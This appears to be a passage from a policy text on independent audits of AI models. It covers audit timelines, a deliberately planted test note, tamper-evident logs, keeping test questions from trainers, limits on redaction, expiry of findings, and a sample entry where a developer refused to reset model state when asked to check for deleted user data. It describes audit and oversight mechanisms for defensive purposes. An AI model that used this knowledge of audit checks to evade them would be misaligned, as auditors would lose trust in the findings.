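The auditor has at least 20 business days, counted from the day the interface passes its positive controls, so that delays from broken software don't shorten the audit. One of these controls is a note deliberately left in place, which the test for leftover information has to detect. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. To keep the tests repeatable, the developer preserves the tested version and all snapshots until the auditor publishes.

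The server logs every operation with its time, software version, seed and snapshot labels, and each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry. Both sides keep a copy of the log. The developer's security staff can read it during the audit, but the people who train the model can't see the test questions.

The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would help an attacker, but may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. The auditor may always publish what the developer refused or redacted, and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated similar rights at OpenAI. The report also names the software version and the declared stores. If the developer changes either, the report's conclusions lapse until someone repeats the affected tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should expire when their assumptions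 no longer hold.

For each refusal, the report gives the request, the developer's reason, the substitute and the conclusion that became weaker. An entry might read:

> We asked to clear and restore the state of the Mamba layers, but the developer refused because its software has no such function. We compared 299 answers from an account whose owner had deleted a diagnosis with answers from a new account, and found no difference. The deleted diagnosis is therefore unlikely to change more than about 1% of answers to questions like ours, but it may still be in the stored state.
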